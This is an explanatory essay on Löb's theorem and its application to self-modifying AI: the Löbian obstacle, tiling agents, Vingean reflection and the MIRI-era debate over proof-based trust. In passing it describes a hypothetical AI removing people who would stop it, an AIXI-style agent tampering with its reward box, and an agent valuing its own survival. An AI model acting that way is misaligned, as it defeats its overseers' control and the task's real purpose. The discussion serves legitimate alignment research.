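# Self-reference and self-improving AI: whether Löb's theorem and related limits will matter for AGI, and whether proof-based solutions carry over

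## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied it to artificial intelligence in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They considered an AI that can rewrite its own program or build a successor, but must first judge whether the new version will serve the same goal. If the AI accepts only what it can prove, Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of making that judgement.

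The limit follows from a fairly short logical argument, but researchers disagree about how much it matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some expect a self-improving AI to need confidence that only proof gives, so it would have to find a way past the limit. Others take the limit as a sign that nobody yet has a good theory of how a reasoner should rely on its own later conclusions. Still others say that real AI systems do not reason by proof and will never run into it.

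### Proof systems, provability and soundness

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, so a computer can check whether any finite list of sentences is a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of zero and always passes from one number to the next, it holds of every number.

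A formal system T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence. T is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. For example, Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but not sound. The axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

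A system that deals only in numbers can still express claims about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed how in 1931 by giving every sentence and every proof a code number. The relation "p codes a proof of A" then becomes a relation between numbers, like "p is divisible by 7" but far longer to write out. So "there is a number that codes a proof of A" is a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it □A and usually read it as "A is provable in T".

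That T proves A is a fact about T, which someone outside can observe, whereas □A is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. If T proves A, then it also proves □A, because the proof of A can be coded and checked. But T does not in general prove that □A implies A, and the whole difficulty comes from this.

### Diagonal arguments

A diagonal argument is a proof that constructs a case a system cannot judge correctly, because the case refers to the system itself. The best-known example shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program H existed, we could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D would run H to find out whether that program stops when fed its own text. D would then loop for ever if H output "stops", and stop if H output "runs for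 ever". When fed its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H said it would do, so H cannot exist.

This is the undecidability of the halting problem. Its method goes back to Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which has a section titled "Application of the diagonal process". Turing devised his abstract machines for research into the foundations of mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. Whether he proved the halting result itself is less clear than textbooks suggest. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many statements that credit him with it and questions whether he deserves the credit. In 1936 Turing was interested in machines that were supposed to print digits forever, and his problem was to tell which of them get stuck.

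The halting argument shows that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Proving that a particular program halts is still possible, and often easy.

The diagonalization lemma lets sentences do what D does: for any property C that T can express, there is a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if B has property C". To construct B, let F(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula whose code is x gives a sentence with property C". Put F's own code number into F and call the result B. Then B is equivalent to "putting F's code into F gives a sentence with property C", and the sentence this substitution gives is B itself. Logicians often gloss such a B as "I have property C". The proofs need only the equivalence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the gloss because the lemma doesn't establish that the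 two sides have the same meaning.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth is the quickest use of the lemma. Suppose T had a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A in its language, T proved "True(A) if and only if A". Apply the lemma to the property of not being true. The result is a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if not True(L)", which is the ancient liar paradox in arithmetical dress. But T also proves "True(L) if and only if L". Put the two together and T proves that L holds exactly when it does not, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T, then, cannot define truth for its own language. (Gödel reached this result before Tarski, on his way to the incompleteness theorems, though convention gives it to Tarski.)

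One consequence bears directly on self-trust. "Everything T proves is true" looks like a single sentence, but T has no word for "true" with which to form it. What T can express is a separate claim for each sentence A:

□A → A, or "if A is provable, then A".

Logicians call claims of this form reflection principles. A sound system makes all of them true. How many of them can it prove?

### Löb's theorem and its proof

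The answer came out of a puzzle. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability and shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin turned the question round: what about a sentence equivalent to its own provability? Nothing obvious settles the matter. Such a sentence might be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and either would fit. Löb showed that it is always provable. His paper also contained a more general statement, which he credited to an anonymous referee, who happened to be Henkin himself. That statement is now Löb's theorem:

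If T proves □P → P, then T already proves P.

If T is sound, every sentence of the form □P → P ("if T proves P, then P holds") is true. But T can prove such a sentence only if it also proves P.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which Löb isolated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them as the derivability conditions. The names here are only for convenience.

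- Checking: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Chaining: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). In words, if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
- Inner checking: T proves □A → □□A. This is the checking condition again, now as something T itself proves.

Now assume that T proves □P → P. The aim is to show that T proves P.

1. By the diagonalization lemma there is a sentence S for which T proves: S if and only if (□S → P). Informally, S is "if this sentence is provable, then P".
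2. In particular, T proves S → (□S → P). By checking, T proves that this implication is itself provable.
3. By chaining, T proves □S → □(□S → P).
4. By chaining again, T proves □(□S → P) → (□□S → □P). Joined to the previous step, this gives □S → (□□S → □P).
5. By inner checking, T proves □S → □□S. So the middle condition drops out, and T proves □S → □P.
6. Here the assumption comes in. T proves □P → P, so T proves □S → P.
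7. But □S → P is exactly what S is equivalent to, by step 1. So T proves S.
8. By checking, T proves □S.
9. From steps 6 and 8, T proves P.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox arises in ordinary speech because people move freely from "it is true that P" to P. In arithmetic the corresponding move is from □P to P, which the assumption allows at step 6 and nowhere else. Without the assumption, the argument stops at □S → □P, which is why it does not make arithmetic inconsistent.

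Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, in other words that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and this proof makes the result less mysterious. Suppose again that T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in T. This is equivalent to saying that "not P" can be added to T without contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

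T cannot prove something so plainly correct partly because its axioms hold in structures other than the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of these structures contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and anything T proves must hold there too. □P means that *some number* codes a proof of P. In such a structure, an extra element can satisfy the formula "codes a proof of P" even though no real proof exists and P is false there.

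Within a large class of principles about provability, no overlooked principle could restore the missing trust. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a simple logic, built from checking, chaining and a formalized version of Löb's theorem, already yields every general principle about provability that Peano Arithmetic can prove, so long as the principle uses only □ and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later work extended this result to many other systems, so changing the axioms does not help much. The same entry contrasts provability with knowledge. Logics of knowledge standardly include the principle that whatever one knows is true, but T cannot have the corresponding principle for provability in general, so it is a mistake to read "T proves that A is provable" as "T knows A".

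Some formal systems are too weak for Löb's theorem and related limits to apply. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, is complete, and a machine can decide every question in it. But such a system cannot express enough about proofs to describe a successor that reasons by proof, so it is of little use to an agent assessing one.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used a toy model of an agent to isolate one difficulty. The agent has a goal G and a proof system T, and it takes an action b only if T proves "b leads to G". It can also replace itself with a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

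Take an agent that runs a dam above a valley town for one night. Its goal is that no house floods. T contains a description of the river, the gates and the streets, and "b leads to G" is a sentence about the outcome this description gives for b, which is true or false whether or not anyone ever takes b. Two actions will be enough:

- *Trickle*: open one gate by a hand's width until morning. The channel can carry this much water, and no house floods.
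- *Surge*: open every gate at once. The low streets go under.

Suppose also that gates left alone do no harm tonight, so that trouble can come only from something the agent or its successor does.

Now a faster program becomes available, and the agent has the option of handing over to it. Handing over is itself an action, so the rule applies: T must prove "handing over leads to G". The agent can read the successor's code, and from the code T proves

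if the successor takes b, then □(b leads to G).

What the agent wants is

if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.

Between the two lines there is a gap, and the sentence that would fill it is

for every action b, if □(b leads to G), then b leads to G.

T can express this sentence because it concerns only claims of the form "b leads to G" and needs no general notion of truth. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot express the general claim that everything T proves is true. The question is whether T can prove this sentence.

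If T proves "if it is provable that b leads to G, then b leads to G" for every b, then T proves it for each b separately. This poses no problem for trickle, because T can prove from the size of the channel that trickle leads to G, and the conditional for trickle follows immediately.

For surge, T would have to prove

if □(surge leads to G), then surge leads to G.

This sentence has the form □P → P, where P is the statement that surge leads to G. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, so the agent's rule permits it to open every gate. The same reasoning works for any other action, so the rule no longer excludes anything. T's description of the valley is presumably also good enough to prove that surge does *not* lead to G. In that case T proves a contradiction, and therefore every sentence.

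So a T that never certifies surge cannot prove the general sentence, and an agent whose rule depends on T cannot use that sentence to approve the handover. Because the successor's proofs come from the same proof system as the agent's own, a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor merely because it acts only on proofs. This is the Löbian obstacle.

The sentence about surge is nevertheless true. We assumed that T is sound, so T never proves that surge leads to G. The "if" clause is therefore false, and the conditional holds. The agent, however, cannot use this argument to prove that its successor will refrain from surge if it knows only that the successor shares its standards of evidence. It can prove that surge would flood the town, but it would also have to prove that T never proves surge safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that there is even one sentence T does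 not prove amounts to showing that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T cannot do that.

Another suggestion is to add the missing trust to T as an axiom stating that whatever the system proves about actions and goals is correct, where "the system" includes the new axiom. But Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, which therefore proves that surge leads to G.

### Why the agent needs general grounds

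All this assumes that the agent tries to approve its successor without first working out what the successor will do. The agent could avoid the general sentence by predicting the successor's choice. If the choice is trickle, T proves directly that trickle is safe, without using any statement about provability.

But an agent usually builds a successor because the successor will find things that the agent would not. A chess program's author, for example, can be confident that the program will play well without being able to predict its moves. Researchers use the term Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict because it is smarter than oneself. The reasoner has to rely on general features of the other agent, such as its goal and its standards of evidence. The obvious argument of this type is that the successor acts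 only on proofs in T and that proofs in T are reliable, but the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from using the second claim.

The same problem arises even if the agent doesn't write a new program. Suppose it considers running unchanged until tomorrow, when it will have found further proofs and will act on them. Tomorrow's agent is also a successor, with the same T and the same rule. Today's agent acts on a proof it already has, but it cannot establish that it would be right to act on whatever it will have proved by tomorrow. It lacks self-trust, the willingness to rely on conclusions that it or its successor will reach later.

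An agent without this difficulty would be a tiling agent, one that approves successors like itself, so that each generation can accept the next on the same terms indefinitely, much as identical tiles cover a floor. An agent that could approve a successor only by giving it weaker powers of reasoning than its own would not tile, because reasoning power would shrink with each handover. *Tiling Agents*, a glossary page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work first circulated, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the conclusions of any later agent will be true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define tiling a little more broadly in *Understanding Trust*, which studies the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time, whatever those properties are. They describe the earlier work on proof-based agents as having met serious obstacles from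 Löb's theorem.

### What does not follow

An AI can still verify some other programs despite this obstacle. If the proposed successor is a simple controller whose code can only ever open one gate by a hand's width, the agent can read the code, prove that the resulting trickle leads to G, and approve the successor. If the successor searches a short enough list of candidate proofs, the agent can run the whole search itself and see the result. Similarly, it is easy to decide whether many individual programs halt, even though no single method works for every program. The obstacle rules out a particular general argument, from "it reasons as I do" to "its conclusions are correct".

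The derivation doesn't suggest that the successor is dangerous, either. In the dam example, the successor has the same goal, the same description of the valley and the same sound proof system as its parent, and it will never open all the gates. A human engineer who is satisfied that T is sound could approve the handover. An agent with only the general argument refuses anyway, but its refusal is no evidence about the successor's safety, because it would also refuse a perfectly reliable one.

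Another proof system can also take the engineer's position, since a claim that T cannot prove may be provable in a different system. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano Arithmetic cannot justify. Similarly, an agent with a stronger system can vouch for a successor with a weaker one, though that falls short of tiling.

The derivation also depends on the agent's rule, which is to act only after finding a proof in T, whether the action is building a successor or opening a gate. The derivation would not apply as it stands to an agent that accepted strong evidence or a high probability, a point that Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong. They add that Armstrong did not show that such an agent would tile.

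## The case that self-improving AI will need formal proof

The researchers who expect a self-improving AI to need proof think it will need it for approving changes to itself. An agent that required proof for every action would fail at most tasks, including catching a bus, because nobody can prove that the bus will come. But mistakes in self-modification may be permanent, and these researchers argue that weaker evidence is not good enough there. Much of the practical importance of the Löbian obstacle depends on whether they are right, since an AI that could safely approve its successors on weaker evidence might never need the general sentence that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

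The argument appears most fully in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an August 2013 interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute. Fallenstein was then working on mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University and had attended two MIRI workshops. Yudkowsky made a similar argument that year when he discussed a draft of the tiling-agents paper with its first readers. The background to both is I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as good as people at AI research makes itself smarter, and so better at AI research, until it far surpasses any human.

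### The argument from confidence

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that improves itself may rewrite its own code a very large number of times. (Empirical: a forecast of how such an AI would develop.)
2. Its goals must survive every one of those rewrites. (Mostly conceptual.)
3. Experiments cannot show how a rewrite will behave once the system is far more capable than anything available for testing. (Part conceptual, part empirical.)
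4. Machine-checked proof is the one known source of extreme confidence in abstract claims of this kind. (Empirical: a claim about the methods people have found so far.)

If all four hold, an AI will need to judge changes to itself by proof, or something very like it, to keep its goals.

Fallenstein speaks of "billions of rewrites", a figure Yudkowsky also used, but she doesn't derive it. It is probably the easiest premise to doubt, because nobody knows whether an AI would become very capable through many small edits or a few large redesigns. The number of rewrites matters because a small risk in each one adds up. If an AI needed only twenty redesigns, each could carry a much larger risk for the same total.

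The second premise rests on a difference between errors in goals and other errors. If a rewrite makes an AI slower, a later version can notice and repair the fault, but later versions would judge an altered goal by that same goal and find nothing to repair. The more carefully they protect their goal, the more firmly they entrench the error. This part of the argument is conceptual, but Fallenstein also needs an altered goal to be dangerous, which is an empirical claim. Her example is a computer whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It could use the atoms in human bodies to build more computers, and it would have a reason to remove people who might try to stop it.

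The third premise concerns whether a change that an AI considers early on would still work as intended once the AI is superintelligent and operates far beyond the Earth. Fallenstein points out that nobody can simulate this without already having such an AI's resources. Nor can anyone gather statistics on a claim like "this design won't destroy the world", because there are few independent examples. However, how much a weak system's behaviour reveals about a stronger one is an empirical question. If good behaviour carried over reliably from each version to the next, tests on the weaker versions would be very informative, but Fallenstein assumes that they would not be informative enough.

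*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gives an example of a search process finding a solution outside its designers' model of the problem. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, that was meant to make an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the system will go on working, is not enough when the stakes are so high. The example is also a problem for formal proof, because a proof about the same simplified board would have left out the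 radio too.

As for the fourth premise, a proof checker goes through a proof line by line, and the result does not depend on how many similar cases anyone has seen. Yudkowsky argued that proofs are as strong as their axioms. If the axioms are true, each proved rewrite in a long series adds no new risk, whereas each rewrite approved by a statistical test, such as an average score on sample problems, does. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of autopilot software, where people want extremely high reliability and often use formal logic to get it.

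Muehlhauser challenged this premise with an imaginary John Doe, who does not reason by formal logic but feels that, with enough time and computing power, he could change himself repeatedly and keep his original goals. If John is right, there must be some way other than formal logic to gain the necessary confidence. Fallenstein answered that people overestimate how much they change themselves. They change their opinions and habits but not the design of their brains, whereas a self-improving AI would probably change its design far more than evolution has changed ours in the last five million years. Muehlhauser agreed, citing his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which transformed how he handled evidence but, as far as anyone knows, did not change his brain's core algorithms.

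This is a fair reply to the claim that people already modify themselves safely, but a weaker reply to John's claim about what he could do with enough care. Fallenstein thought John was probably wrong, and that if a human could do it, it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check them. But that repeats the fourth premise, so anyone who doubted it before will still doubt it. Her strongest argument is that nobody had shown her another method. Muehlhauser also relayed a proposal from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, to use a statistical tool called a martingale. Fallenstein thought it would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still require extreme confidence.

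### Approving a successor without predicting it

If the argument succeeds and the AI must prove that a successor is safe, it still has to find a proof that works for a successor smarter than itself. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares (January 2015), examines how an initial agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. People may never specify a superintelligent system directly, and may instead build a less capable one that goes on to create it. The result would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its changes.

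A parent AI cannot verify its successor by working out what the successor would do in each situation and checking that every action is safe, because an agent that could do this would already be as smart as the successor. Backward induction, a procedure from game theory in which a player works out the last moves first and reasons back from them, fails here for the same reason. Given enough time, the parent might simulate the successor's program step by step, but it would then be doing the successor's thinking itself and would have no reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle. It is a conceptual point, and it allows the parent to predict some of the successor's actions, but not all of them.

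Soares and Fallenstein compare two military machines. Engineers could use current methods to verify that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general that runs an entire war is harder to verify this way, because its value lies in strategies that nobody thought of beforehand. Anyone who approves it must rely on some abstract description of how it chooses strategies.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recounts that Deep Blue's programmers had such a description when it played Garry Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so. An observer of a strong chess program can become surer of the result while becoming less sure of the next move.

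For agents that reason by proof, the Vingean principle becomes a rule about the form of the proof. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the successor's inputs, internal states and outputs should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". At the dam, the parent may not argue that the successor will choose trickle and that trickle is safe. It has to establish something of this form:

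for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.

The usual theory of rational choice offers little help. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each option by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the highest. To score the option of building a particular successor, it needs probabilities for what that successor will do. Bayesian decision theory supplies these, but it assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that such an agent can already calculate which optimal policy its future self will follow, so believing that this self will act rationally amounts to believing that it will follow that particular policy. The theory therefore leaves out the ignorance that makes trust necessary. This is why MIRI's researchers turned to formal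 proof as a model. An agent that reasons by proof does not know everything that its axioms imply, but it can still prove general statements about another agent that reasons in the same way.

One would like such an agent to reason, in Soares and Fallenstein's version, that its successor uses reasoning similar to its own, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning must therefore be sound as well. The Löbian obstacle rules out the middle step, though a person would find the argument unremarkable.

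The demand for proof comes from the high stakes, and the proof must be general because the successor is more intelligent than the agent. But the agent cannot obtain the most natural general proof. Soares and Fallenstein list as an open problem how agents can gain very high confidence in others that use similar reasoning without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.

### What the proofs would cover

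The case for formal proof does not require an AI to prove that its actions will turn out well. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein calls the agent that acts only on such proofs a toy model and says that any practical AI will be uncertain about many things and will have to reason with probabilities. She does not think that using probabilities alone removes the difficulty, because she expects diagonal arguments to cause trouble for simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning too. She then divides the work between proof and probability.

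Proof covers only the AI's own code as it would run on an ideal computer, because on a real one a cosmic ray may always hit a transistor and make the program go wrong. The AI has to use probability to reason about the physical world, including the physical computer. Once it has proved that a program has some property on ideal hardware, it can use error-correcting techniques and statistical reasoning to make it extremely likely that the program keeps this property on a real machine. At the dam, the AI might prove that its control code never sends a command to open the gates beyond a certain width, whatever the sensor readings. It would rely on probabilities for the accuracy of the sensors, the condition of the gate motors and the behaviour of the river.

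Fallenstein does not ask for the same proof everywhere, even within the AI's own code. She thinks an AI might well adopt a machine-learning algorithm for processing images because it has worked on many problems, without a full explanation of why it works, since the AI can recover from a mistake there. The AI would still prove some things about the algorithm, such as that it always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it performs correctly under assumptions that usually hold. But she would not accept this lower standard for the code that checks whether future rewrites follow the same goals. Yudkowsky similarly thought that something like mathematical reasoning might suit particular types of self-modification at some stages of development, especially changes that could corrupt how the system represents or interprets its goals. He also expected self-modification to take place,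 at least at first, inside a computer chip, which behaves predictably enough for proofs to apply.

Confining proof to code does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Call a rewrite safe if, on an ideal computer, it leaves the goal and the checking code intact. A parent that wants to approve a successor which will go on rewriting itself needs to know that

for every rewrite r, if □(r is safe), then r is safe.

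The sentence no longer mentions the river or the gates, but it has the same form as the one in the dam example, and Löb's theorem blocks it in the same way.

MIRI's researchers did not all state the need for proof as strongly as Fallenstein did in 2013, when she said there was "exactly one way" to reach the required confidence. In the agenda she wrote with Soares a year later, they claimed only that high-confidence reasoning in critical situations "may require something akin to formal verification". In the abstract accompanying MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper on Vingean reflection, they called it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In comments that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2016, a MIRI researcher wrote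 that the systems they had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

### Whether verification can scale

Even the limited division of labour requires a lot of formal verification. Muehlhauser had supposed that engineers would verify only a few critical parts of a future AI, as they do with flight-control software. Fallenstein instead expected the AI to prove theorems about all of its component parts. Muehlhauser was surprised, and objected that formal verification scales very badly. The computations become intractable, and people have to spend many hours writing a correct formal specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do, before anyone can verify a complicated system.

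Fallenstein predicted that future AIs would be able to do formal verification because they would be smarter than people and would not tire of turning an idea into a long chain of boring lemmas. She also suspected that humans find verification laborious because our brains store our intuitions about why a program works in a different form from the one a proof system needs. Designers who built a mind from scratch could give it intuitions about code that translate easily into formal proofs, and it might do much of its thinking about code by working with such proofs directly.

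Her first reason answers the complaint about labour, and later evidence on AI-written proofs bears on it. It does not answer the complaint about intractable computations, because the computation some problems require grows so quickly with their size that extra intelligence may not help much. It also leaves open who ensures that the specification is right. A tireless AI can prove the wrong theorem as easily as the right one, and "keeps the same goals" is much harder to specify than the behaviour of a sorting program. Her second reason assumes that an AI's designers chose how it represents its reasons. Muehlhauser had already remarked that logic-based AI was generally far less capable than machine learning, and in machine learning the designers leave most of that choice to the training process.

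Some researchers still want self-modifying systems to prove that a change is justified before making it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an early version of this idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once its internal proof searcher has justified the change. Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and in large language models is a reason to look again at systems that inspect and modify themselves. Such systems have been hard to analyze formally because the meaning of a program can change while it runs. She proposes that every modification carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system as it changes. The Löbian obstacle would still arise if the system itself, rather than a person, had to approve a successor that uses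 the same proof rules.

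## The case that the obstacle points to a missing theory of reasoning

Someone who expects no AI to prove theorems about its successors can still think the Löbian obstacle matters. Soares, who was then running MIRI, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He also agreed with a sceptical reviewer that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, but he defended the research on other grounds.

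Soares expects any AGI to reason under deductive limits. It will face questions whose answers follow from what it already knows but which it has no time to work out, such as whether a long computation will end by printing a 7. Uncertainty about such questions is called logical uncertainty, and Soares thought that nobody had an adequate theory of it. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π, but knows no shortcut for calculating them, should be about as confident that a certain very late digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and any assignment of probabilities that fully respects logic must give the right digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0.

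He studied it with logic because a theory of uncertainty about programs needs a language for claims like "this program outputs 7", and logic is the main one mathematicians have. He said MIRI would gladly switch to better tools.

The Löbian obstacle arises when a reasoner reasons about its own program. Another reviewer had suggested an easy way around it, which was to add reflection principles repeatedly to the agent's proof system so that it could approve a successor, which could approve another, for any finite number of generations. Soares replied that this helps in a sense, but that choosing a large enough number was never the difficulty, because MIRI had no arithmetical agent that it wanted to run. He regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that the best models of abstract reasoning break down when a reasoner has to reason about itself. Adding more levels of trust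 would not fix that problem.

This gives the obstacle a smaller role than it had in Fallenstein's argument. Soares feared that people would build a smarter-than-human AI without understanding how it does its abstract reasoning, and he doubted that they could then make it safe. He was not predicting that Löb's theorem would one day stop an AI from approving a safe successor. He even shared the sceptical reviewer's expectation that principled probabilistic reasoning would not have analogous problems, because people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought his real disagreements with Open Philanthropy's advisers were about how hard safety is without that understanding and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first, and Löb's theorem settles neither question.

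### When approximations inherit a failure

Another reviewer expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps, and doubted that a foundational problem in logic mattered to them. Soares answered that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. This is true for only some of the ideals that heuristics might approximate.

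It is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, discards those that its observations contradict, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes the actions that they predict will bring the highest reward. Suppose the reward is a score from a box that marks the agent's answers. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, pointed out that if the agent can break the box, its best plan is very likely to be opening it and making it give the highest score every time. A practical version would consider fewer hypotheses and fewer plans, but it would still rank plans by their predicted score. It might answer the questions as intended while it was too weak to think of tampering with the box. Any improvement that let it find that plan would lead it to tamper, because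 the fault lies in maximising the score, which the practical version also does.

The halting problem is a counterexample. A perfect halting checker cannot exist, but a cruder one can run a program for a million steps, return "stops" if it has stopped by then, and return "can't tell" otherwise. This checker is never wrong. The diagonal argument uses a program D that runs the checker on D itself, loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops otherwise. When the checker runs D, D spends its first million steps running the checker, so the checker returns "can't tell", and D then stops. The checker did not recognise that D stops, but its answer was not false. The contradiction arises only for a checker that must always give a definite answer, which the cruder checker does not have to do.

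A heuristic reasoner might escape Löb's theorem in the same way. The theorem concerns a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" without exception, whereas a heuristic reasoner may believe only that its conclusions are usually right. But Soares noted that diagonal arguments are not specific to logic. A reasoner that estimates its own reliability can encounter a claim that refers to that estimate. To tell whether the failure carries over, we need to know which feature of the proof-based agent causes it and whether the heuristics share that feature. Soares's remark supports research into what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails, which is how he used it, but it is weak evidence that heuristic reasoners will fail. It also assumes that the heuristics approximate some ideal reasoner. Training selects whatever works on its examples, and the result need not approximate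 any design that theorists have studied.

### Christiano's defence

In 2013 Paul Christiano, whose probabilistic treatment of logic MIRI often cited as progress, defended the research in an online discussion. Steinhardt had objected that people predict their own future behaviour perfectly well despite Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument for why AIs should be different. Christiano agreed that people manage it, but he thought nobody yet had a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He pointed out that people were also good at mathematical reasoning before anyone formalised it, and he thought formalising it had still been worthwhile.

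When asked for a concrete decision that an agent might get wrong, Christiano suggested offering the agent ten dollars to kill itself. An agent with useful work ahead of it should refuse. But to see that its survival is worth more than ten dollars, it needs some reason to think its later decisions will be good, and an agent that relies only on particular conclusions it has already proved may have no such reason.

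He accepted that real agents would probably not use logic in this naive way. In his view, moving to probabilities weakened the impossibility proofs but did not provide possibility proofs. An impossibility proof, like the derivation of the Löbian obstacle, shows that no agent of a certain kind can have the desired self-trust. An agent that reasons with probabilities may fall outside that kind, but to show that it can trust itself, someone has to describe such an agent and prove that its trust is consistent and well founded. Christiano knew of no case where anyone had done this. He was writing three years before MIRI's work on logical induction, which Soares cited as a recent success in avoiding the standard paradoxes of self-reference.

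Christiano did not expect Löb's theorem to cause a disaster either. He worried that people might be able to build powerful AGI without a good framework for understanding its behaviour, and would do so. He thought they would most likely need to understand reasoning well to build powerful agents, in which case developers would have to work out the theory anyway and MIRI's head start would hardly matter. Developers have since trained very capable neural networks without a theory of how those systems reason, which counts against that guess and makes his concern more pressing, though it doesn't show that work on self-reference would address it.

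### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

MIRI's researchers looked for gaps in the theory by asking what they still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. In *MIRI’s Approach*, Soares imagines a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. More computing power would not help, so there must be some part of the problem that people do not yet understand.

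Both Soares and a wiki entry, *unbounded analysis*, illustrate the method with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another the way the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation of the game. No computer is big enough to run it, and it took several more ideas and 47 years to get from there to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. But Shannon had shown that the task was to search a tree of possible moves. Poe didn't know that, so he could not have begun to write a practical chess program.

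For tiling agents, the first design to try is a parent that simulates its successor exactly. This is easy with unlimited computing power, but the parent has to be larger than the successor, so agents would shrink with each generation. *Unbounded analysis* recommends turning the flaw in such a solution into a new requirement, in this case the Vingean principle. In the next model, agents search for proofs with no time limit, in a world whose rules they know. This model is still extremely unrealistic, but the Löbian obstacle appears in it, so it keeps at least part of the difficulty.

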